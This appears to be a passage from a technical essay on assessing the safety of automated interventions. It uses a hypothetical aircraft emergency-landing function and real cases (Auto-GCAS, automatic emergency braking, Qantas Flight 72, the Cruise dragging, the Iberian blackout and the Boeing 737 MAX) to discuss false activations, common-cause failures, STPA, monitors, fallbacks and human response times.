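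The formula for R leaves out this effect, which can be much larger than the direct harm. Suppose false activations annoyed pilots into switching off the emergency-landing function on half of their flights. R would rise from 0.22 to 0.56, because half the flying would return to the unprotected rate of 0.90. More than twice as many people would die, and none of the additional deaths would be counted as an error of the function.

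Still, designers can't follow the ranking exactly. Any system that can pull up can also do so at the wrong moment, and only removing the system would rule out interference completely. Designers therefore need a nuisance criterion, a rule for deciding which pull-ups count as unneeded. In 1998, Huffman and colleagues knew of only one such criterion for warnings. A natural rule for an automatic pull-up is that it is a nuisance if it starts before an alert pilot would have begun to recover.

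*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* also ranks preventing nuisance activations above recovering the aircraft. It describes how engineers worked out the criteria with the help of a recovery system that the pilot activates. Such a system presumably lets engineers see how late a pull-up can begin before pilots feel it is overdue.

By late 2010 the developers had recorded 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 test flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command, the Air Force command responsible for its fighters. Those tests are good evidence about whether the pull-up works but weak evidence about φ, because 103 flights are far too few to measure how often the system would interrupt ordinary flying.

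By 2016, more than 600 F-16s had the system and the Air Force had counted four saves. The highest count since then is in the Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, which credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The system was still in service in March 2026, when Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) showed technicians maintaining its components.

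The laboratory also attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to collisions with the ground while the aircraft was under the pilot's control, and claims that the system can prevent 98% of these. The laboratory ran the system's development, and the 98% is a claim about capability, not a count of saves. The saves themselves are better evidence because the system waits until the last moment, so an aircraft that it pulls up would very probably have crashed. But a full comparison would also require a count of the unneeded pull-ups.

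The emergency-landing function can't copy this solution entirely, because when a pilot is unconscious in level flight, there is no last moment to wait for. The lesson about switching off still applies, since a pilot who has had to override the function twice may well disable it before the third flight.

### Automatic emergency braking

Cars provide far more data. *Automatic emergency braking* applies the brakes when its sensors detect an imminent crash and the driver has braked too little or not at all. The best measurements come from PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. Nine carmakers supplied equipment records for 98 million vehicles, and analysts matched these with police reports from 16 states. They compared crashes that automatic braking might prevent with control crashes.

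*Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (PARTS, 2025) found that cars with automatic emergency braking ran into the vehicle ahead 49.1% less often. For crashes with moderate or worse injuries, the reduction was 55.3%. An earlier analysis of the same data, *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (PARTS, 2025), found that the reduction in all front-to-rear crashes grew from 46% in model years 2015–2017 to 52% in 2021–2023.

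Braking for pedestrians is much less effective. The later study found 8.5% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles. It estimated 10.0% fewer fatal and serious crashes, but had too few cases to be sure of any effect.

The PARTS figures compare cars built with the system to cars built without it. They don't show whether the driver had switched it off before the crash. This is useful to a regulator because the result already includes any drivers who switched the system off because the braking annoyed them. The systems also varied widely between models, so the average doesn't describe any particular design, learned or conventional.

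These figures count only crashes in which the equipped car hit the vehicle in front. If the equipped car brakes for no reason and the driver behind runs into it, that crash isn't counted and doesn't reduce the 49.1%. That driver also gained nothing from the system, so the argument that everyone shares the risk and the benefit doesn't apply.

NHTSA's 2024 rule for new cars and light trucks, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, aims to address both missed and unneeded braking. NHTSA expects it to save at least 362 lives a year. The rule requires a car to avoid touching the vehicle or pedestrian dummy ahead in every test. It also includes two tests in which the car should not brake. In one, the car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate of the kind that covers trenches at roadworks, which can cause false readings in some sensors. In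 the other, it passes between two stationary cars in the neighbouring lanes. The system may not slow the car by more than 0.25 g (a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity) beyond the driver's own braking in either test.

Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, wanted no false braking in these tests. NHTSA replied that the weak braking the tests allow is hard to measure and unlikely to cause a crash. Industry groups objected that two scenarios can't represent real traffic and that a carmaker could program a car to pass them. NHTSA accepted that the tests are only a baseline and "by no means comprehensive", but kept them because they guard against known weaknesses. That is reasonable for a minimum standard, but an assessor can learn almost nothing about φ from a car passing both tests.

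Carmakers also argued that the no-contact requirement would increase false braking, because the system would have to act earlier. Simple physics supports this argument. A car travelling at speed v that can slow down at rate a must start braking at least v/(2a) seconds before it would otherwise reach a stationary obstacle. If a is 9 metres per second squared, that is about 0.6 seconds at 40 km/h, the top speed in the older voluntary tests, and 1.2 seconds at 80 km/h, the top speed in the new test. At 80 km/h the system therefore has to start braking twice as early, when the sensors have less information and the driver might still steer around the obstacle.

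NHTSA answered that swerving at high speed works only if there is free space alongside and the driver can control the car. It also expected better sensors and software to prevent false braking. The carmakers were right that braking earlier with a given sensor causes more false alarms, but a better sensor can allow both earlier braking and fewer false alarms. NHTSA based its expectation on the progress between the 2020 and 2023 models. One of the six 2023 cars it tested avoided the vehicle ahead at least once in every condition, although in the hardest one it succeeded in only two of five runs.

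By November 2026, NHTSA had reported in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* that the technology had "not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary tests, 2025 models still had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in poor light. Despite the headline, the extension is only a proposal, which would move the deadline for large carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031. An industry lawsuit against the rule had been on hold since February 2025, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, published in April 2026.

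There is still little evidence on false braking in service. *NHTSA*, an article in the trucking publication Land Line, mentions an investigation, open since 2023, into 18 complaints that certain Freightliner trucks braked with nothing in the way. Some of the trucks stopped completely in their lane. The complaints can't be turned into a rate without the number of trucks and the distance they covered.

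NHTSA considered making cars record what happened whenever the system cut their speed by more than 20 km/h. Mitsubishi objected that nobody had an objective definition of a false activation. Volkswagen objected that judging whether an activation was false would usually require camera footage, which most current vehicles can't store. NHTSA left the requirement out of the rule. In its 2026 proposal, it asks carmakers and the public for data on false braking and the dangers of unexpected braking.

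## Analysing the worst failures

The formula for expected fatal accidents assumed that the emergency-landing function lands safely in 97% of the emergencies it detects. A real developer might get such a figure from test flights in a healthy aircraft with a safety pilot on board. An assessor needs to know what could make that rate much lower in a real emergency. To find out, they need to break the intervention into steps, look for ways each step could fail, and then work out which failures could happen together.

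### Failures at each step

An intervention has five steps. The system senses the situation, judges whether to act, acts, informs other people and hands back control. For each step, analysts ask what would happen if it were absent, wrong, early or late, or if it went on too long or stopped too soon. Some of the 30 combinations make no sense, but going through all of them can reveal failures that nobody had thought of.

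The table shows some of the worst results for the emergency-landing function as specified earlier.

| Step | Failure | How it could happen | Worst effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sense | Wrong | The height reading sticks at 3,000 feet | The function flies the aircraft into the ground |
| Judge | Absent | The unconscious pilot's arm rests on the controls, and its small movements keep restarting the ten-minute count | The question never appears and nobody lands the aircraft |
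| Judge | Early | A pilot who is steering around a storm has no time to answer the question | The function takes over from a pilot who was coping |
| Act | Stopped too soon | The pilot slumps onto the disconnect button just before landing | Nobody flies the aircraft for 15 seconds |
| Act | Too long | The satellite signal never returns, and the function keeps holding its height | The aircraft runs out of fuel |
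| Inform | Absent | An electrical fault silences the radio | The aircraft lands on an occupied runway |
| Hand back | Early | A pilot who has just woken up answers the question and then passes out again | The function may wait ten minutes before asking again |

The specification for the disconnect button is flawed. After one press, the function waits 15 seconds for an answer before taking over again. That delay is harmless at 5,000 feet, but on a normal three-degree approach at 100 knots, an aircraft descends about 130 feet in 15 seconds, so an accidental press below that height may leave nobody flying when the aircraft reaches the ground. The function could instead keep control near the ground until the pilot answers, but then a healthy pilot who sees a lorry on the runway would have to wait several seconds for control. Requiring two separate presses at low height might be a reasonable compromise,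 because a slumped pilot is less likely to press the button twice.

### When the emergency damages the system

Multiplying the small probabilities of "the pilot is unconscious" and "the sensors fail" is reasonable only if the two events are unrelated, as when the pilot has had a heart attack. An electrical fire can fill the cabin with smoke and also burn through the wires to the sensors and the radio. Ice, a bird strike or a loss of cabin pressure can likewise affect both the pilot and the equipment. In the King Air landing of 2025, a fault in the aircraft endangered the pilots. The aircraft's navigation and controls kept working, but a different fault might have disabled those too.

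This is a *common-cause failure*, in which one event disables several things that analysts assumed would fail independently. Emergency systems are especially exposed to it because they have to work when something else has gone badly wrong.

Suppose that 35% of real emergencies also corrupt the function's inputs, and that the function then lands safely only 20% of the time. Its overall chance of success is

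0.65 × 0.97 + 0.35 × 0.2 ≈ 0.63 + 0.07 = 0.70

Failed interventions now cause ten times as many fatal accidents as before. The total number of fatal accidents rises from 0.22 to 0.48 per million flight hours, compared with 0.90 without the function. The function is still worth having on these numbers, but it prevents about half of the fatal accidents instead of three quarters. It now stops being worthwhile at 38 unneeded interventions per million hours, down from 55.

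Even this may be too optimistic, because it still assumes a 95% detection rate. A fire that damages the height sensor may also damage the display that shows the pilot the question.

A fault tree shows where the extra failures come from. The event at the top is "the function takes control but does not land the aircraft safely". Without a common cause, any of three events is enough to bring it about:

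- both sources of position and height are wrong
- the function flies the approach badly
- the runway is unusable.

If each source is wrong on one flight in a thousand, independently of the other, both are wrong on one flight in a million. Nearly all of the 3% of failures therefore come from the other two branches.

The common cause adds a branch in which the emergency corrupts the inputs and the function cannot land safely without good ones. Its probability is 0.35 × 0.8 = 0.28. Multiplying is valid because the 0.8 is conditional on the inputs being corrupt. The original branches still apply to the other 65% of emergencies and add 0.65 × 0.03, or about 0.02, for a total of 0.30.

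The second source of position and height does not protect against the new branch, and a third of the same kind on the same wiring would not either. Better flying would help little, because even if the function never failed with good inputs, its overall success rate would rise only to 0.72. If it could land safely in 60% of the emergencies that corrupt its inputs, the rate would rise to 0.84. The developer should therefore spend money on a height sensor of a different type, with separate wiring and its own battery, before trying to improve how well the function flies with good inputs.

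The 35% is invented, and a real value would be hard to find. Assessors could sort past cases of pilot incapacitation by cause and identify which causes would also have damaged the aircraft. There may be few well-documented cases, but even a rough estimate would be better than the zero that analysts implicitly assume when they multiply the probabilities.

### Qantas Flight 72

Duplicated sensors can also fail to help when only one is faulty. On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth. It had three units that measured airspeed, altitude and *angle of attack*, the angle at which the air meets the wing. One unit began sending brief false values, or spikes. The autopilot disconnected, and the crew received warnings both that the aircraft was close to stalling and that it was flying too fast.

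Two minutes later, the flight-control computers reacted to spikes in the angle of attack. A very high angle means the wing may stall, so protective software lowers the nose. The aircraft pitched down to 8.4 degrees and threw most of the people without seat belts against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were hurt. The captain immediately pulled back on his sidestick, but it had no effect for about two seconds. Less than three minutes later, the computers lowered the nose again, but less sharply.

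The computers did compare the three units' angles. According to ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report by Australia's transport accident investigators, the computers normally used the average of the angles from the first two units. If either angle differed greatly from those of the other two units, the computers switched to a remembered value for 1.2 seconds. This worked for almost every fault, but not for several spikes 1.2 seconds apart.

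One bad sensor was enough to defeat this protection, because the flaw was in the logic that compared the sensors. A simple fault tree would show the failure as needing at least two bad sensors. The faulty unit also marked the false air data as valid, and its built-in tests could not detect the problem. Airbus had used peer reviews, a safety assessment, tests and simulations when it developed the flight-control system in 1991 and 1992. The ATSB found that none of them had revealed the flaw in the logic. Automated searches in simulation may be better at finding such an unlucky sequence.

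It was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours on this family of aircraft. The investigators classified the effect as hazardous rather than catastrophic and concluded that its frequency was within the limit for that class. The design met its target partly by luck, because no one knew about the flaw and so no one had estimated its rate beforehand. A defender of the standard approach could still say that it worked, since accidents of this kind were rare, nobody died, and Airbus later redesigned the logic. But a developer with a few thousand hours of test flights could not tell a design like this from one that fails a hundred times as often.

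The emergency-landing function could have a similar flaw, for example if a faulty sensor kept reporting a loss of cabin pressure. A single faulty sensor also triggered the software involved in the 737 MAX accidents. The designers' assumptions about the pilots also mattered a great deal in those accidents.

### System-theoretic process analysis

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed *system-theoretic process analysis* (STPA) to find accidents that can happen even when every part works as designed. STPA treats safety as a problem of control. The six questions about each step of an intervention come largely from STPA. The method has four stages.

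1. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them, such as an aircraft too close to the ground with nobody in control.
2. They draw the *control structure*, which shows who or what controls each part of the system, what commands it can give and what information comes back.
3. They ask when each command would be dangerous if a controller failed to give it, gave it, gave it at the wrong time, or applied it for too long or too short a time.
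4. They look for reasons why a controller might do this, including a false picture of the situation.

One command for the emergency-landing function is "take control". This is dangerous if the pilot is avoiding another aircraft and is too busy to answer the question, even though the sensors, software and display are all working correctly. A fault tree could include the same event, but only if the analyst thought of it first, whereas STPA prompts the analyst to look for it.

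STPA also covers people and organisations. The control structure includes the air traffic controller who clears the runway and the company that updates the function's list of open airports. If an update arrives late, the function may choose a closed runway.

STPA's main weakness is that it doesn't rank the risks it finds. An analysis can easily produce hundreds of dangerous scenarios without probabilities. Supporters can reply that probabilities for software mistakes and human decisions are often guesswork, but a developer with money to fix ten of 300 problems still has to choose. Ranking by severity helps only partly, because many of the scenarios end in the same crash. Assessors could give priority to scenarios that no other safeguard would stop, and use fault trees to estimate probabilities for those whose events have known failure rates. The remaining scenarios should stay on the list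 without a probability, since leaving them out would treat their probability as zero.

### Analysing interactions early in design

Many of these problems are cheaper to fix before the system is built. In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) propose a method for finding them at that stage. Analysts start with a diagram in which the person and the machine each cycle through observing, interpreting, deciding and acting. Wherever information or a command passes between the two, the analysts work through a general list of failures, adapted to the application, and trace each failure's causes and effects through the diagram.

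Analysts build the list by examining each exchange in more than one way. They examine the person's intent by asking whether someone might use the output for something its designers never intended, or stop using it altogether. They examine the machine's behaviour by asking whether it might be inaccurate or persistently biased, give different answers to the same input, react strongly to small changes, handle uncertainty poorly, or perform badly near the edge of the operational domain. These questions suit learned systems, which can fail in all of these ways even when no part is broken.

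One example is an imaginary AI that recommends where to fit an unplanned landing into an airport's schedule. The example draws on a December 2023 incident in which a controller with a high workload missed an earlier chance to land an aircraft with a fuel emergency. If the controller can't understand the recommendation in time, they may learn to ignore the AI, or may accept its advice without understanding it. The analysts find two possible causes of this problem: unusual data near the edge of the domain, and a schedule that keeps changing in response to small changes in the input.

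The same analysis could help with the learned monitor in the emergency-landing function, which can make the question appear earlier. If the monitor's score keeps crossing the threshold, the question may keep appearing while a healthy pilot is flying, and the pilot may start to answer without thinking or switch the function off. A standard remedy is *hysteresis*, which here means that the score must fall well below the threshold before it can trigger the question again.

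Larwood and colleagues don't test whether their method finds more hazards than existing ones, and they offer no fixed procedure for tracing effects. They also acknowledge that a system may struggle to detect that it is near the edge of its domain. The method is therefore a good source of questions for a design review, but an assessor shouldn't treat a completed analysis as evidence that the design is safe.

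### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

A robotaxi accident in 2023 shows how a manoeuvre intended to make a situation safer can make it more dangerous. On the evening of 2 October, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors company. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h), according to Smart Cities Dive. It ran over her with one wheel and stopped. It then started the manoeuvre that was intended to make the situation safer, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h). She survived with severe injuries.

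Cruise hired an engineering firm, Exponent, to find the technical causes. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports Exponent's finding that the car mistook the impact for a side collision and therefore pulled over. According to Carrier Management (2024), the car could instead have made an emergency stop where it was. Most of the woman's body was outside the view of the car's lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

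Two other errors contributed. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the car failed to recognise that it was already in the lane next to the kerb. The car also briefly detected the woman's legs but didn't classify or track her, although a camera showed her feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. Exponent found nothing wrong with the sensors.

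A fault tree that starts from broken components could therefore miss this accident. An analyst using STPA would take the command "pull over" and ask when it would be dangerous. One such case is when someone is under the car, so the analyst would next ask how the car could detect that. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, explains that the car was trying to reach a "Minimal Risk Condition", the industry's term for a safe fallback state. The term implies that risk will be lower once the car reaches that state, but doesn't cover the risk of getting there.

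Koopman argues in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) that Cruise could have avoided the dragging by making the car wait for a remote operator's confirmation before moving after a crash with a pedestrian. The remote staff seem to have known about the dragging almost immediately, so someone may have been available to help. Waiting for a minute is usually tolerable on an ordinary city street, though it can be dangerous in other places, such as on a railway crossing.

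It is less certain whether the car could have avoided the first impact. Exponent concluded that the car couldn't have predicted the accident, but Koopman thinks it had several possible ways to avoid hitting her. Cruise also paid the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its dealings with regulators, and Bryant Walker Smith (2024) points out that the firm's clients include Cruise and General Motors. The finding about the pullover is still fairly credible, because it reflects badly on the company that commissioned it.

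### The Iberian blackout

The Qantas and Cruise accidents each involved a single vehicle. Protective systems can also be dangerous in combination, as happened on 28 April 2025, when mainland Spain and Portugal lost almost all electric power within half a minute. The blackout affected more than 50 million people.

The voltage of a grid depends partly on *reactive power*, which moves back and forth between the grid and equipment without doing useful work. Power plants that absorb reactive power help keep the voltage down. In Spain, many wind and solar plants absorbed it in fixed proportion to the power they produced, whatever the voltage was. Plants also disconnect automatically when the voltage gets too high, to avoid damage. This is sensible for a single plant, but the plant then stops absorbing reactive power, which raises the voltage for the others.

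ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing from the association of European grid operators, gives the sequence of events. At 12:32:57 a disconnection near Granada removed 355 megawatts of generation. Nineteen seconds later, plants near Badajoz disconnected, removing another 727 megawatts. Plants in five provinces followed within about two seconds, removing another 928 megawatts. Each loss pushed the voltage up further, and by 12:33:24 the grid had collapsed.

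Automatic *load shedding*, the last line of defence, made the voltage problem worse. When a grid loses generation, its frequency falls, and load shedding disconnects some customers to restore the balance. This is usually right, but it also raises the voltage, as Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025) explains. The expert panel confirmed that load shedding had worked as designed, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. It was designed mainly for a shortage of generation, not for a rapid rise in voltage.

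Red Eléctrica, which operates the Spanish grid, puts much of the blame on power plants. It says that several disconnected while the grid voltage was still within the limits. It reports that the voltage at Granada was below 418 kilovolts before the disconnection and 424 afterwards, against a limit of 435. It suspects that transformers inside the plants had not adjusted to the rising voltage, so the plants' own equipment may have been exposed to excessive voltage even though the main grid was not.

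Red Eléctrica has a stake in this explanation, because it was responsible for managing the voltage. The evidence is less clear for some other disconnections. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports a reading of 435.4 kilovolts at one of the Badajoz disconnections. The panel cautioned that the loss of generation might already have affected that reading, and didn't know why the plants there had disconnected.

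The panel's final report spreads responsibility more widely. Protection at some plants did act below the required voltage or without a delay. But several large conventional plants also absorbed less reactive power than they should have, and Spain's high voltage limit left little or no margin before plants were entitled to disconnect. Operators had to switch on other voltage-control equipment by hand, which took too long.

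Grid operators normally plan for the loss of any one major component, a rule known as *N-1*. Red Eléctrica's list of failures goes up to "N-12". Rising voltage linked many of these failures in a *cascade*, in which each failure helps to cause the next. Multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent would therefore greatly underestimate the risk. An assessor who examined only one plant would probably have classified an unnecessary disconnection there as minor.

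At some point between 11:04 and 11:09 that morning, two railway transformers had also disconnected while the grid voltage was within its limits. Red Eléctrica calls this a prelude to what may have happened later elsewhere. The panel now wants operators to investigate every unexpected disconnection during normal operation, which is a good way to find bad settings before they combine to cause a larger failure.

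None of this required AI, but learned systems could make such failures more likely if many machines use copies of the same model. Suppose a storm causes erratic flight in several small aircraft, and some of the pilots are too busy to respond to the system's prompt. Their emergency-landing functions might all choose the same nearby airport. The first aircraft would land and stop on the runway with its engine off, blocking the runway for the second. Testing one aircraft at a time would not reveal this problem.

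### Limiting the harm that a failure can do

Analysts won't find every failure in advance, so designers also try to limit the harm an undiscovered failure can do. They can restrict the system's authority, add an independent monitor or provide a safe fallback.

*Authority limits* are easiest to use when harm builds up over time. Suppose the emergency-landing function may descend at no more than 4,000 feet per minute, and a separate device needs 15 seconds to detect and stop a wrong descent. The aircraft could lose about 1,000 feet, plus the height it needs to level off. A rule against descending to within 2,000 feet of the highest ground nearby would probably leave enough room, whatever caused the mistake.

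However, the calculation depends on a correct height reading, which the emergency may have corrupted. The function also has to go below 2,000 feet to land, so it must lift the limit when an error is most dangerous. Limiting the duration of a command doesn't always help either. On Qantas Flight 72, the first nose-down command lasted less than two seconds, but that was long enough to injure people, and the aircraft descended 690 feet before the captain recovered it.

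An *independent monitor* checks the system's behaviour against simple rules and stops it if necessary. The monitor can be conventional software even if the main system is a learned model, so engineers can check its rules line by line. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot for capturing space debris. The robot's developers introduced faults on purpose and found that monitors could detect them. The experiments also revealed requirements that appeared satisfactory in simulation but ran into the limits of the physical hardware. Such tests only cover faults that someone has thought to introduce.

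The benefit also depends on how independent the monitor is. Suppose that the function gives a dangerous command in one intervention in a thousand, and the monitor misses one dangerous command in a hundred. If the errors are independent, a dangerous command gets through once in 100,000 interventions. But if 10% of the dangerous commands come from bad data that also deceive the monitor, the rate is

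0.001 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.00011

or about one in 9,000. That is 11 times as high, and making the monitor's own rules perfect would barely change it. The monitor needs its own sensors and power supply, preferably of a different type.

A monitor can also stop an intervention that was going well. If the pilot is unconscious, switching off the function is no safer than letting it make a mistake, so the monitor must have a fallback to switch to.

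That is the purpose of a *safe fallback*, but not every situation has one. Farrell and colleagues also describe a mine-inspection drone that is meant to retrace its path and land if it loses its signal. This seems sensible in a tunnel, since the drone has just flown that route safely. But it still has to avoid the walls and anyone who has moved into its way, so the fallback also needs working sensors. Pulling over was the wrong fallback for the Cruise car because it had misclassified the collision. In Spain, disconnecting was safe for each plant but not for the grid.

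If the satellite signal never returns, the emergency-landing function should do something better than hold its height until the fuel runs out, possibly over a town. After perhaps 20 minutes, it could use its compass, its airspeed and a stored map to head for flat, thinly populated land, then descend slowly with the wings level. Its position estimate would get worse with every minute of waiting, and the landing would probably wreck the aircraft, but the pilot would have some chance of surviving and people on the ground would be at less risk.

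## Checking whether a person can take over in time

Designers often count a person among the safeguards. For example, if the emergency-landing function takes over from a healthy pilot, designers expect the pilot to notice and cancel it. The assessor should count the pilot as a safeguard only if the pilot will almost always do both in time.

### Comparing the two times

The *time needed* is the time a person takes to notice, understand and act, plus the time the machine takes to respond. It has to be shorter than the time available, but both vary. A pilot may react in 4 seconds on a quiet flight and in 20 seconds when the radio is busy, and a wrong turn leaves more time to correct it at 10,000 feet than beside a mountain.

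In *The Need to Update Design and Certification Performance Standards for Operator Intervention*, Sherry and Bashatah treat the time available to intervene and the time a person needs as distributions. They define the *probability of failure to complete* as the share of cases in which the person finishes too late. They want developers to work out the range of time available for each hazard and compare it with the time needed over a range of scenarios. Developers would win approval only if the probability of failure was below 0.1%.

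Suppose a loose bag slides onto the emergency button, and the pilot has 10 seconds to cancel before the function takes over. A developer who allows 1 second to detect the problem and 3 seconds to react will conclude that the pilot has 6 seconds to spare, but can't tell from that calculation how many pilots would take longer than 10 seconds.

A more realistic assumption is that the time needed follows a *lognormal distribution*, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. Most people are then fairly close to the median, but a few take very much longer. If the logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.5, about one person in six takes more than 1.6 times the median, and about one in 44 takes more than 2.7 times. With a median of 7.7 seconds, the chance of needing more than 10 seconds is

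1 − Φ(ln(10 / 7.7) / 0.5) = 1 − Φ(0.52) ≈ 0.30

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below x. If many alarms sound at once and the median rises to 15.2 seconds, the chance of failure is 0.80. (The first result matches the value of u in the earlier formula for fatal accidents, and the second would raise the total from 0.22 to 0.47 per million flight hours.)

| Time available | Failures with a median of 7.7 seconds | Failures with a median of 15.2 seconds |
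|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 30% | 80% |
| 20 seconds | 2.8% | 29% |
| 30 seconds | 0.3% | 8.7% |
| 60 seconds | 0.002% | 0.3% |

To meet the 0.1% limit, the pilot would need about 36 seconds on a quiet flight and 71 seconds under many alarms. The 60-second question in the function's specification would therefore meet the limit on a quiet flight but not under many alarms. Both times are underestimates, because typing a number and choosing an option takes longer than pressing a button.

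The time available varies too. If it is also lognormal, with a log standard deviation of 0.3, its median has to be 47 seconds instead of 36 to meet the limit on a quiet flight. The situations that leave the least time may also set off the most alarms. If the logarithms of the two times have a correlation of −0.5, the median has to be 67 seconds. An assessor who compares only typical values will miss nearly all of this.

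Sherry and Bashatah don't derive their 0.1% limit, and a single limit is hard to defend. Suppose a fault occurs once in 100,000 flight hours and kills people whenever the crew respond too late. If they respond too late 0.1% of the time, the fault would cause a fatal accident once in 100 million hours, ten times the rate the FAA allows for catastrophic failure conditions. For a fault that occurs only once in 100 million hours, a failure rate of 10% would meet the FAA's limit. The acceptable failure rate should therefore depend on how often the person has to step in and on what happens if they fail.

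Sometimes no human response would be quick enough. Sherry and Bashatah examined 48 accidents involving automated vehicles. In seven of the ten rear-end collisions with usable data, the driver could have avoided the crash only by braking harder than 0.7 g, which they considered infeasible. In the other three, harder braking would have been enough. They left out 13 of the 48 accidents for lack of usable data, in some cases because the operator never acted. Leaving out accidents where the operator never acted is reasonable when measuring response times, but an assessor has to count them as failures because the operator didn't complete the task.

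### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed soon after take-off, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people. On both flights, a wrong reading from one angle-of-attack sensor caused software called MCAS (the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System) to push the nose down repeatedly.

Boeing had added MCAS because the aircraft's larger engines tended to raise the nose at high angles of attack. The software lowered the nose by moving the stabiliser, the adjustable horizontal surface at the tail. Pilots could stop or reverse this movement with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS activated again five seconds later if the sensor reading was still high. To disable MCAS completely, they had to use two cutout switches that disconnected the stabiliser's electric motor.

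Boeing relied on pilots to deal with an unintended activation. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) lists four of the company's assumptions:

- Pilots would readily recognise the problem and could counter it by moving the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
- Countering it would not require exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots would immediately adjust the trim to relieve the extra force on the controls.
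- Pilots would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised.

Boeing applied these assumptions to all its models, and they were consistent with FAA rules and guidance. Based on them, Boeing classified an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", two classes below "catastrophic".

This classification also permitted a design in which one bad sensor could set off MCAS. The FAA doesn't allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe, so a catastrophic classification would have ruled that design out. By assuming that pilots would respond quickly, Boeing removed the main reason to check one sensor against the other.

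Boeing tested the pilots' response in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as fast and for as long as MCAS would. It told the NTSB that it wanted to study how pilots responded to the movement, whatever the cause. It therefore left out the sensor fault and the warnings the fault would produce. After deciding in March 2016 to extend MCAS to lower speeds, Boeing repeated the evaluation and kept the same classification.

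| What the pilots experienced | Simulator test | Accident flights |
|---|---|---|
| Stabiliser moves and the nose goes down | Yes | Yes, repeatedly |
| Control column becomes heavier | Yes | Yes |
| Column shakes to warn of a stall | No | Yes |
| Alerts that airspeed and altitude readings disagree | No | Yes |

On the Indonesian flight, operated by Lion Air, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The captain's control column began shaking as the aircraft took off. The first officer asked the controller what altitude and speed the radar showed. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots used the trim switches to counter each movement, but only partly countered the last few.

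The Ethiopian Airlines crew had diagnosed the problem correctly, because they discussed the cutout switches and then apparently used them. But the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, and they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. About 32 seconds before impact, someone briefly used the electric trim again, so the switches were apparently back on. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

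On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had the same sensor fault, turned off the electric trim and flew on to their destination. So the procedure worked if pilots reached it in time. But this crew went through several activations before they used the switches, and they then switched the trim back on, which brought the problem back. The NTSB found that the pilots' responses differed on the three flights and that none matched Boeing's assumptions. Three flights are enough to reject the claim that trained crews will respond correctly at once, though too few to estimate a failure rate.

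The certification process also made the gap in the simulator test easy to miss. In *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of regulators from several countries, explains that the process for modified aircraft focused on what had changed and what the change affected. The angle-of-attack sensors were the same as on the earlier 737, so the process gave nobody a reason to ask how they might affect MCAS. The panel also found that nobody had marked MCAS for extra scrutiny of its effects on pilots. As a result, nobody designed tests for that purpose.

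In its review of the aircraft, the FAA (2022) listed MCAS's dependence on a single sensor, its repeated commands and the extent of its authority among the safety issues. Correcting these issues reduces the need for pilots to respond quickly, which is more reliable than training them to respond faster.

### Where the three seconds came from

The assumption that pilots respond within four seconds comes from instructions for test pilots. FAA guidance often allows one second for recognising a failure and three seconds for starting to respond. The delay is meant to make the tests more realistic, because a test pilot knows which failure is coming and could otherwise correct it immediately. The three seconds apply in climb, cruise and descent. They drop to one second during manoeuvres and on approach, and to zero just before touchdown.

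The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that manufacturers seem to use these response times as predictions about ordinary pilots. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds the stabiliser would move just over one degree, which a pilot should be able to overcome. On the accident flights, the first activation lasted nine or ten seconds, long enough to move the stabiliser roughly 2.5 degrees, and MCAS then repeated the command.

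The review traced the three seconds back to an FAA circular on autopilots dated 8 July 1968. Crews then watched the autopilot constantly because they didn't trust it. Modern autopilots rarely fail, so pilots have less reason to watch them closely. The reviewers found no studies to support the figures. They also noticed that manufacturers had to justify a recognition time only if it was shorter than one second.

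A standard figure lets regulators compare test results from different aircraft, and it may be about right for a sudden, violent failure that the pilot can feel. But it can't be right for every failure, because some develop slowly and automation can hide others until it reaches its limits.

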